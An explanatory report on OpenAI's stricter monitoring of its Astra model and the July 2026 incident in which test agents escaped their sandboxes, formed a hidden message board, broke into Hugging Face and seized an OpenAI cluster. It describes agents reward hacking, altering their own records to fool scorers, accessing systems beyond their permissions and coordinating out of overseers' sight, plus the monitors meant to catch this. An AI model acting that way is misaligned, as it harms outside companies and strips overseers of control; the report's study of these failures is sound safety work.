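# OpenAI's stricter monitoring of its Astra model after AI hacking incidents in 2026

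## What did OpenAI announce in August 2026?

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, said that it would monitor its unreleased AI model Astra more closely than its earlier models and pause internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security rules. The company's tests had shown a jump in Astra's skill at programming and computer security, which includes finding and exploiting weaknesses in other people's systems. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that other models it had made had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets.

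OpenAI gave the news first to Axios, an American news site, which reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI's own short blog post, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), says that the company had concluded the night before, after several days of internal tests and based on expert assessments as well, that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability in Astra. Critical is the higher of two danger levels in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy that links levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. For hacking, it means roughly that a model can attack well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI calls the tests preliminary in the post and gives no scores.

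### Terms the announcement relies on

OpenAI's monitoring rules cover training and evaluation for one set of models, and nearly everything for Astra. Much of a modern model's skill at long tasks comes from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model tries tasks and the training process adjusts it towards whatever earned a high score. Inference means running a model to produce output, whether for a customer's chat or an engineer's experiment. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Developers run many evaluations before a release, including some that test for skills they don't want the model to have.

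An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. Many agents can run on one model at the same time, each with its own copy of a task. Developers put agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, so that the agents' actions affect nothing outside. For example, an agent asked to edit a presentation edits a file inside the sandbox, which should have no effect on the rest of the company's network.

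Current models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. A second system can read this reasoning alongside the model's actions to look for misalignment, which means the model is pursuing aims, or using means, that its developers did not intend. Misalignment does not imply malice, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do well on a test.

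### The five measures

In the post, OpenAI lists five steps that concern activity inside the company and among its testing partners. It introduces the list by saying that it had also scaled up tests of the safeguards it would need for an eventual release.

OpenAI began with stricter security controls for "higher-capability models" in general. Most limit what a model can reach, through isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and sandboxes for running code. Others add monitoring and detection. The controls also include encryption and stronger protection for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without OpenAI's safeguards.

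OpenAI paused only the internal Astra activities that did not yet meet the strengthened controls, though some headlines suggested a broader pause. The post does not specify how much work was paused or when it would resume. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that some Astra training and evaluation met the requirements, while "a significant number" of workloads remained on hold. It also disclosed a separate two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. Later news reports often treated the two pauses as one.

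OpenAI said it had put in place "universal monitoring for risky actions and misalignment" across all agentic uses of Astra, including training and evaluation. Automated monitors assess the model's chain of thought and trigger a security response, which can include reviewing and interrupting high-risk activity.

Only the post of 18 August makes clear how much of the "universal" monitoring was new. Until that summer, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on the largest reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. Other runs in which models used tools could go unmonitored. The revised rule requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship at the time. For Astra, it also requires monitoring of all other inference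 with tools, such as when an employee gives the model a programming job outside training or testing. As worded, the rule does not cover Astra answering a question in plain text without tools.

The two posts also differ slightly in how firmly they state this. On 7 August OpenAI wrote that it had implemented the monitoring, within a day of reaching its conclusion about Astra. On 18 August it wrote that it had "added an additional monitoring requirement". Some systems may not comply with a requirement right away, so the later wording is the safer guide to what was true in early August.

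The remaining two measures are promises to work with outside organizations. OpenAI said it would work with "relevant government agencies and select AI safety organizations" to test Astra's capabilities, but did not name any. It also said it would recommend security controls to the outside partners that run higher-risk tests on its behalf. Partners that test a model's hacking skills need such controls because they have to contain the model during the test, which OpenAI had failed to do in July. The post does not say whether partners must follow the recommendations to get access.

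### Three models that are easy to confuse

Astra is a different model from the unnamed pre-release model involved in the Hugging Face intrusion, though the two were easy to confuse. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the intrusion to a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". Astra, also a powerful pre-release model, appeared in the news two and a half weeks later. OpenAI had tried to prevent the confusion in an update on 28 July, when it said that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face.

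The model that drove the intrusion was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, it is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and was trained for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things. Only a few staff used it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it Internal Model 1 (IM1). The independent evaluation group METR, which examined the agents' behaviour with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research, calls it HPIM ("highly-persistent internal model") in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it.

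GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI was already selling it and had rated its hacking ability High, the level below Critical. The agents in the July test ran it with reduced safeguards because the test was meant to measure the most it could do. Some repeated a break-in that the internal research model had worked out, and some copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

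OpenAI said in its announcement of 7 August that Astra "was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face", and nothing published since contradicts that. The announcement left out a related incident that appears in the technical report. On 19 July, agents running another internal model, from the same family as Astra, gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI describes this model as distinct from Astra, with different post-training, the late stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. It also treats the takeover of its cluster as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

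OpenAI released Astra on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. Two days earlier, Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that only a limited group of testers would be able to use the model's full power.

### How the German news agency dpa told the story

Many readers in Germany learned of the announcement from a report that dpa, the country's main news agency, sent out in the early hours of 8 August. A regional newspaper, Ostfriesen-Zeitung, ran a version titled *OpenAI will neue KI nach Hacking-Vorfällen härter überwachen* (roughly, "OpenAI to monitor new AI more strictly after hacking incidents"). This version correctly reports that the pause covers "internal activities" with Astra that do not yet meet the stricter precautions, but it differs on three other points from what OpenAI had written or from what later came out.

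dpa reported that OpenAI had concluded that Astra could find weaknesses and carry out complete cyberattacks on its own, and that these abilities had reached a critical level. OpenAI had said only that it could not rule this out. The difference had little effect on what the company did, because it applied its strictest security rules based on the possibility alone. But it matters for understanding what Astra could do in early August, because the tests had failed to show that Astra was below the critical threshold, which is weaker than showing that it was above. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported, on 18 August, that the company "had determined" that Astra presented a Critical risk, although OpenAI's own post still said that day that the model "may meet" the threshold.

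Sources differ on why OpenAI acted. dpa presented the controls as a response to the hacking in its headline and opening sentences. In its post of 7 August, OpenAI gave Astra's test results as the reason and mentioned Hugging Face only to say that Astra had no part in the attack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026), published the same day as dpa's report, followed OpenAI's account and attributed the pause to Astra's skill at cybersecurity tasks.

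In a post on 18 August, OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident and, "separately", the evidence about Astra had together added urgency to its work on safeguards. The company played down the incident's role to reporters that day. Fortune quoted it as saying the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the company also said the incident had underscored the urgency. By 26 August, OpenAI was writing that it was strengthening its safeguards "in response to this incident" and, separately, to Astra's capabilities.

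The order of events suggests that each account is right about a different part of the programme. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, before the Astra results, OpenAI halted inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then let work resume case by case while it wrote stricter rules. Those steps were a response to the hacking, largely as dpa reported. The extra measures for Astra, including the monitoring of every run with tools, date from the conclusion about Astra's abilities. The July break-in very likely influenced how quickly OpenAI moved in August, but the company's own policy would have required it to act on Astra's results even without the break-in.

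dpa also wrote that the model which broke into Hugging Face had done no harm, though later reports showed that agents had taken private data and code. There was reason for caution even at the time, since Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had reported unauthorised access to internal datasets and credentials on 16 July. In its next report on the subject, which ran on 19 August as Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *OpenAI stärkt nach KI-Hacks Schutzvorkehrungen bei Tests*, dpa put "as far as is known" in front of the same claim.

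In other respects, dpa gave more information than OpenAI's post. It reported that OpenAI had noticed the attack only afterwards and that models from Anthropic and Meta had also entered other companies' systems during tests. It also covered a talk at the Black Hat security conference, where OpenAI staff said that agents had been communicating undetected for weeks before the break-in and that some of their tasks had been impossible to complete. dpa gave less detail about the new safeguards. It said that OpenAI would monitor and shield its capable models more strongly, but did not mention that the monitors read a model's reasoning or that there were plans for testing by governments and safety organisations.

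### Main dates, May to September 2026

- 12 May: During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal server, the first entry on what OpenAI later called an unintended message board.
- Late May: A team inside OpenAI sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- 8 to 13 July: Agents taking a hacking test get onto the internet and break into Hugging Face.
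- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose model was behind it.
- 19 to 21 July: A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and OpenAI makes its involvement public.
- 7 August: OpenAI announces the closer monitoring of Astra and the pause on work that does not meet the new rules.
- 18 August: OpenAI describes its expanded monitoring and discloses the two-week training pause.
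- 26 August: OpenAI publishes its technical report on the intrusion, and METR publishes the findings of the independent investigation.
- 3 September: OpenAI releases Astra as GPT-6 Astra.

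## What did OpenAI's models do to Hugging Face?

Between 8 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet, took control of part of Hugging Face's production systems (the computers that serve its users) and copied private code and data. No person directed them. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks. In each, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents attacked Hugging Face to find material that would help them cheat.

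### From a first note to control of the package server

The problem began in training, two months before the attack. Many of OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the agents in them could install software from a package server, an internal service that many sandboxes shared. The package server had internet access to fetch the software.

OpenAI dates the first stray file that agents wrote to this server to 20 April in its technical report. On 8 May, an agent with a spreadsheet task found that it needed online files it could not open, and tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server. On 12 May, another agent, which lacked a protein database file, left the note that OpenAI counts as the first message: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By 13 May, other agents had found such notes and were adding their own. They used the ordinary login that OpenAI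 had given them for installing software, so the message board itself involved no hacking at first.

By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the package server, partly with the help of information from the board. On the same day, other agents that had got online by a different route found six login tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly. They used the tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a small relay there for their own web traffic. OpenAI has found no link between this episode and the July attack, but its agents were already misusing Hugging Face accounts about six weeks before that attack.

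On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package server. They created their own accounts on it and within days could run commands there. Their traffic grew until the server failed late on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day, closed the route the agents had used to become administrators, and had a rebuilt server running early on 6 July. The rebuild also erased the message board, though the staff handling the response did not understand what the board was.

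### The attack, 8 to 13 July

OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. According to METR, researchers launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel, many of which could run for days. The first agents METR studied started at about 21:00 UTC. According to OpenAI's log, agents were back on the internet about three hours later.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible started a new message board by posting a request for ideas on the rebuilt package server. Other agents soon found it, and three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On 9 July, agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. This gave them a more convenient base on the internet than the package server.

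The agents turned to Hugging Face in earnest on 10 July. One agent found 14 user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they allowed changes to the accounts, and shared them on the board. For the rest of the day, agents asked for access to private datasets, and the owners granted a few requests.

Early on 11 July the same agent extracted passwords and keys for Hugging Face's production systems from one of the company's servers. Hundreds of agents stopped other work and joined in. By about 16:00 UTC one of them was running its own commands on a Hugging Face server, and that evening the agents spread to more servers and gained full control of at least one. OpenAI reports that within 13 hours of those first commands, the agents had administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of computers managed together).

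At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why, but suspects that some outside process shut them down. Later that day, the remaining agents collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging, and connected to its private company network. They downloaded source code in the early hours of 13 July.

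Agents also changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories on 13 July and opened a proposal to merge the change. Nobody merged it, and it never reached the production systems. Hugging Face then locked the agents out. Some seem to have mistaken this for a technical fault. METR describes one that blamed the errors on an overloaded service and decided to wait for it to recover.

### How large was it, and what did the agents take?

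About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

These figures are estimates. METR's team analysed some 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. The team warns that relying on these agents may have made the attackers look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. The number of agents on the board is probably the most reliable count, because the team could trace nearly all of a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them.

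In a technical timeline of 27 July, Hugging Face instead counted actions, reconstructing about 17,600 between 9 and 13 July. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) reprinted the timeline's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. A chart in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an article on an Italian technology site, shows 7,677 actions on 11 July, almost twice as many as on any other day. The 17,600 actions include preparations outside Hugging Face's systems. The agents spent only about two and a half days inside them, according to a passage of the timeline that skybrian quoted on the discussion site Tildes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

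OpenAI says its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and read "limited internal data". According to OpenAI, this data included private files, one of them 731 megabytes, from CyberGym, a hacking test related to ExploitGym. OpenAI also says agents copied some of the private material into public datasets on Hugging Face's platform, in at least one case in encrypted form.

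Hugging Face says the agents opened five customer datasets, all of which appear from their names and files to concern the two hacking tests, and that the only other customer records they read were technical data about search queries. OpenAI had written in its first statement, on 21 July, that the models obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's "production database". *Hugging Face Breach*, a summary of the case by the security company SOC Prime, points out that this was too broad, because Hugging Face's defences blocked attempts to connect to its main database and the agents got into a smaller internal one.

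The agents therefore had far more access than they used. A human intruder, or agents with a different goal, could have used the same administrator rights and credentials to steal customers' data on a large scale or alter the models that people download from the site. Hugging Face found no sign of either.

### Hugging Face's account

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, with a system that uses language models to separate real warnings from noise in its security data. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it said that an autonomous AI system had run it from end to end, but it could not identify the model or who was responsible. By then it had closed the flaws that let the attacker in, rebuilt the affected computers, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the case to law enforcement. It had also checked the software it publishes and found it clean. As a precaution, it advised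 users to replace their access tokens.

Hugging Face's investigators wanted to use AI models to analyze the record of the attack, which held more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack material, and the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. The company says the analysis then took hours instead of days. It also noted that the attacker had worked under no such restrictions. This turned out to be largely right, because OpenAI had switched off its filters against hacking for the test.

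The two companies were at first investigating the same event without knowing it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It got in touch again three days later, after an alert on its own systems, because it had found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), highlights that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so. The credentials were among those the unknown attacker had taken.

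In OpenAI's statement of 21 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked the company for its collaboration. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he soon called for $100 million in computing resources for cyber defence and for the release of the details of the hack, so that others could study them.

### Effects on other companies

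The attack affected other companies less. On 28 July OpenAI reported that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the attack. The agents used one account as a relay and base and another for storage, and only read from the remaining two. The first two seem to match cases in the later technical report. One is the customer's application on Modal, where the agents controlled that customer's workspace, but Modal confirmed that they did not control the underlying platform. The other is a user's account at a software storage company that OpenAI does not name, where the agents kept credentials and attack material from 9 to 13 July.

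OpenAI also said its models had entered "a few accounts" during other tests. It says it has found nothing else as serious as the attack on Hugging Face.

### How the agents organised themselves

OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone on its own task, but on the board they divided up the work. Some looked for weaknesses or credentials, while others mainly passed on information and assigned jobs. They sometimes called the group a "swarm" or a "collective" in their reasoning.

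One agent stood out as a coordinator. It joined on the morning of 9 July and happened to have the same task as the agent that had started the board, but a much larger budget. That agent gave the coordinator its notes. The coordinator then sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had received work that originated with the coordinator, often through other agents.

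Most of this agent's assignments concerned ways to fool the test's automatic scorer, and it played only a minor part in the attack on Hugging Face. Other agents directed the attack, including the one that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, so there was no single leader. Agents moved between projects and often took a job because it was open, with little thought about whether it would help with their own task.

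The agents also developed rules for sharing tools and access. An agent could claim a job as its "owner", or post HOLD, STOP or VETO to keep others from interfering. During the attack, one agent asked the rest to hold while it prepared to copy a dataset, and OpenAI quotes another that decided to wait for permission. On 13 July, after one agent mistakenly posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could check who wrote them. At least 19 agents used the system that day, for 429 messages.

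The agents' attempts to coordinate did not always work. METR describes an agent that announced a risky step, waited about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Another agent found that someone had overwritten its work despite its HOLD. OpenAI quotes a complaint about an agent that kept blocking a shared queue and ignored requests to pause.

The agents' cooperation went furthest in experiments that were likely to end one agent's run. To learn how the test was scored or how its computers restarted, agents asked others that had little budget left to try things that could crash their own runs. Several agreed. When one hesitated, another pressed it, arguing that its chances were gone anyway and the result would "save hundreds". A single agent could not have run such experiments, since it would not have been there to see the result.

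### Agents that refused

A few agents refused to take part in the attack. OpenAI quotes one that read on the board that others were breaking into Hugging Face's servers and concluded: "clearly unethical. We won't." Others left after recognising the activity as hacking, and some took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data.

More often, agents objected to a single step. An agent that had found email credentials in the Modal application asked the board whether it could use them to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people into giving something away), and the first complied. The agent that vetoed it appears to be the one that had earlier found the Hugging Face credentials and opened the way into the company's servers, since both go by the same name in METR's report.

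Agents could also drop their objections quickly. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this for authorisation and carried on.

METR counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that more than 90% of them took part. Many of those noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face lay outside their task. METR also searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. Some agents instead reported their concerns to the message board, treating it as the proper authority.

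### The takeover of OpenAI's cluster, and Astra's part

The activity continued after the lockout at Hugging Face. The agents had regained administrator control of the package server on 13 July, a week after OpenAI rebuilt it, and a later group of agents found the message board and kept using it.

In a separate test run, agents running a relative of Astra that OpenAI did not intend to release found material that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used it to become administrators there again. On 19 July they then gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The cluster supported the virtual computers in which OpenAI's agents work, so the agents controlled part of the system that was supposed to contain them. OpenAI's log for that day shows that agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the company's own security monitoring tool. They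 also changed network settings in a way that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet.

Most of this happened after the first security alert, which came at 12:03 UTC. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. Early on 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that had held the board's messages. OpenAI says that neither the attack on Hugging Face nor the takeover affected its customers' data or its products.

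OpenAI says Astra took part in neither event. The company's statements of 28 July and 7 August covered only the attack on Hugging Face, not attacks on OpenAI's own systems, so they were narrower than they may have sounded.

The evidence from outside OpenAI is stronger for the Hugging Face attack than for the cluster takeover. METR attributes all or nearly all of the agents in the attack to the internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, though it cannot exclude a small contribution from other models. The investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, did not examine the takeover because it was outside the agreed scope of their work. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the claim that a relative of Astra, rather than Astra itself, carried out the takeover.

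OpenAI treats the takeover as separate from the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier, but the agents in the takeover got in using what the earlier agents had left behind. The takeover shows what a model from Astra's family could do in July under test conditions, with that head start. It is harder to say whether Astra would have behaved the same way, because the two models differed in their post-training.

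## Why did the agents leave their test and attack another company?

OpenAI traces the attack on Hugging Face to four patterns of behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. After the attack, the company looked for the origins of these patterns by running automated monitors over millions of training and testing records. It had tuned the monitors to catch the kinds of behaviour it already knew about. METR's investigators did not examine training, so this part of the explanation rests mainly on OpenAI's analysis.

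### Cheating that training rewarded

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. This is an old problem in reinforcement learning, and it happens because the reward only approximates what the developers want. A decade ago, OpenAI gave the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

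Most of the reward hacks OpenAI sees today are simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website or in an earlier version of some code. OpenAI points out that reward hacks are hard to distinguish from legitimate shortcuts, because a clever shortcut can be exactly what a user wants from an agent.

Some of the cheating during the internal research model's training went well beyond shortcuts. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it could send test inputs to a hidden copy and compare the results. The agent used a flaw in this setup to reach the hidden copy and pasted it into its answer. In its reasoning, it wondered whether this raised "a grading integrity issue", then decided, "We just need solve. Fine." It received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

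Another agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice social media site, but the interface offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, gave itself administrator rights and used them to change the time, which also earned it a reward.

OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal research model. Agents searched for hidden files or evaluation code, inspected network and system settings, and tested the limits of their tools. They did this most often when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken.

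The trend is consistent with OpenAI's explanation but doesn't prove it. OpenAI's published curve for probing covers only part of one training run, and the company reports no comparison with a model trained without those rewards. It says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to the model's readiness to use similar methods in the hacking tests.

At least one model besides the unreleased one also tended to cheat. Fortune (2026) reported on 22 July that when METR measured how long models can work alone, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat so often that METR could not confidently assess the model's abilities.

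### Tasks that no model could solve

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which is built from real software flaws. Each task gives the agent a program, a description of a known flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent must turn the flaw into an attack that runs code with rights it should not have. This is hard even for strong models. In the paper's experiments, which had a two-hour limit, the best model solved 157 of the 898 tasks.

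Some flaws cannot lead to such an attack. A bug may crash a program without giving anyone control of it, for example, and the people who build a test cannot always tell in advance which flaws can be exploited. According to METR, the agent that started the main message board in July had a task with a flaw that couldn't be. After at least seven hours, the agent concluded that the flaw could never lead to the flag, because the program discarded the flawed code's output before any other part could use it.

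OpenAI checked its records and found that none of its models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Tasks from this unsolved group made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. If OpenAI counted each task once, the agents discussed at most about 15 of the 700 solved tasks.

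A gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance, but part of it may arise because agents with impossible tasks run for longer and have more time to come across the board. Agents that solve their task submit the answer and stop.

The number of impossible tasks may also be higher than 198. METR reports that ExploitGym's creators estimate that agents cannot exploit 30 to 40% of the programs through the intended flaw, which would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks. That estimate could be too high, but some of the 700 "solved" tasks may also have no legitimate solution, because OpenAI's scorer accepted any correct flag, however the agent had obtained it.

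Training also included broken tasks. Two in May had missing files, which led agents to probe the package server and leave the first note there. OpenAI says it did not intend these tasks and tries to repair them, but that unstable systems and small configuration errors are hard to eliminate at the scale of its training. An agent that works honestly on a broken task gets no reward, and if another agent gets around the problem and is rewarded, training reinforces the workaround.

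### Models that rarely gave up

OpenAI had trained the internal research model to be persistent because long, difficult work requires persistence. In the hacking test, agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible, and they used forbidden methods more the longer they worked. OpenAI describes these tasks as "without a safe exit". It has since started to reward agents for stopping or reporting a broken task, which suggests that its earlier training didn't reward this enough.

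In the test, OpenAI also ran its models at several levels of reasoning effort, some far above what its products offer, which let agents keep working for longer than usual. Agents set to higher effort levels were more likely to join the message board.

More effort gives an agent more chances to break rules, even if it doesn't make the agent more willing to. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) made this point on 20 July, the day before the company disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. It described limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw failures that the existing pre-release tests had missed, and the company paused access until it had added new tests and safeguards. OpenAI therefore already knew that persistence was a risk, but it ran the July hacking tests without comparable protections.

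### Notes between agents

For some tasks, OpenAI gives agents a tool for delegating work and exchanging messages, and trains them to use it. OpenAI believes its models carried the habit over to tasks without the tool.

This happened rarely in training, and it usually began by accident. An agent would save a note in a shared system as a memory aid or to see how the system worked. Another agent that found the note would sometimes infer that other agents were present and reply in the same place. In an example that OpenAI calls hypothetical but highly representative, an agent writes into a web address that its answer to question 12 is 42 and that it needs the answer to question 19.

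During one training run that contributed to the internal research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. This pattern would be expected if training reinforced only the exchanges that raised agents' scores, though OpenAI has not shown that this is the cause.

The internal research model was also partly trained while the first message board was in use. After the rebuild of the package server erased that board, agents started two new ones on 8 July, about five hours apart. METR found that the agent that started the second, much larger board did not know about the other new one. This repetition looks more like a learned habit than a lucky discovery. However, the agents ran on the same few models, were stuck on similar problems and could all reach the same shared service, so they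 might have had the same idea without any practice.

### How agents took on each other's goals

Some agents noticed that they were doing the group's work instead of their own tasks. One wrote in its reasoning that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Others, like the agent that took "GO" as authorisation, set aside their doubts because of messages on the board.

An OpenAI researcher suggested to METR that training in collaboration could explain why agents accepted such requests, but METR's agreement with the company did not allow it to investigate this. OpenAI offers less evidence for this pattern than for the others. It quotes examples from the test but gives no figures on whether the behaviour grew during training.

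Direct orders seem to have played a limited part, judging by METR's figures. The investigators had AI agents sort the reasons that 100 attackers who joined in the busiest hour, between about 08:00 and 09:00 UTC on 11 July, gave for joining. An agent could have several reasons. Only 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping other agents or strengthening the group. Sixty-six wanted credentials or infrastructure for shared use, which fits OpenAI's account of agents working for the collective.

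The agents probably followed each other's example more than their orders. One agent recognised that attacking outside systems went beyond its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

### The stricter check that did not exist

The agents already had answers that would have passed. According to METR, within about four hours of the first message on the main board, they had figured out how ExploitGym generates its flags and confirmed that the method worked. They could then produce the flag for any task without solving it.

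They held back because they expected the scorer to check more than the flag. After getting online, some agents read the paper by Wang and colleagues and its published code, and they warned the others on the board. In the paper's version of the test, capturing the flag is "a necessary but not sufficient condition for success", and a separate AI agent reads the record of the attempt to judge whether the solver used the intended flaw.

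METR reports that OpenAI also instructed agents to use only the specified flaw and told them that other approaches would fail. But OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, so any agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had.

The agents called themselves "poisoned" once they had seen a flag they had not earned. They thought the scorer would find the flag in their records and disqualify them, so they started large projects to make cheating look legitimate. Some tried to replace the program they were supposed to attack with an easier one, and others tried to alter the records of their own actions or interfere with the grading. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in altering their records. The agents were nearly always trying to fool the automated scorer, and only rarely reasoned about hiding anything from people.

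The agents hoped Hugging Face would have records of earlier ExploitGym runs that showed how the scoring worked. Some thought it might also host part of the scorer, or the programs they had to attack.

OpenAI calls this a failed attempt at "metagaming", which means reasoning about how a test or training process works to get a better score. Some agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had obtained the correct flag. OpenAI says the agents did all of this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

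Many of the agents would probably have submitted their flags and stopped if they had known how the scorer worked. Their mistake helps explain the attack but does little to excuse it, because they expected a check against cheating and worked for days to defeat it. They would have had even more reason to do so if the check had been real.

### Were the agents after answers or the scorer?

OpenAI and METR emphasize different motives. OpenAI says in its blog post that agents trying to look up solutions online were "a primary driver" of the incident, and in its technical report it compares the attack to stealing the solution to a task. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer.

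METR's evidence comes from the same 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents that gave it | Main reason, approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 of 100 | 60% |
| Task solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 of 100 | 30% |

Nearly all the agents gave a reason related to the scorer, but most were also looking for solutions or records, so the difference is mainly in what METR's analysis took to be each agent's main reason. METR warns that these reasons are hard to separate, since a record of someone else's attempt could contain a solution, a clue about the scoring, or both. The investigators also didn't have time to check the AI's sorting in detail.

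The sample covers one hour, after agents had found a way into Hugging Face's servers. The search had begun two days earlier, when the agent that started the main board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face. The dataset contained attempts at CyberGym by another company's model, and CyberGym shares many tasks with ExploitGym. The agent that later became the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers also aimed to find earlier attempts at its own task. It reasoned that even failed attempts might contain new ideas.

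OpenAI's account is also broader than its headline explanation. It covers the months of training, when looking up answers was the most common form of cheating, and the blog post describes the mistaken belief about the scorer at some length. METR's explanation of the attack itself is probably closer to the truth, because most of the agents on the board already knew how to produce a correct flag and an answer key would have helped them little.

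The distinction affects how to prevent a repeat. A developer can keep an answer key out of reach. But if agents are trying to learn how a check works in order to fool it, every check becomes a target, including any monitoring they believe will affect their score.

### What difference did the missing safeguards make?

OpenAI ran the test without several protections that its customers' agents have. The test agents lacked the filters against hacking and the system prompts that OpenAI uses in its products. System prompts are standing instructions to a model, including instructions to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. The test also had no second model to review risky steps before the agents took them.

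After the incident, OpenAI built a new test of how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks infrastructure outside its task. Adding the system prompt and surrounding software from one of OpenAI's products could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. The blog post and one passage of OpenAI's technical report name ChatGPT as the product. Another passage of the report describes a drop to less than 1% of the original rate with the setup from Codex, the company's programming agent. These could be two separate results or two descriptions of the same one.

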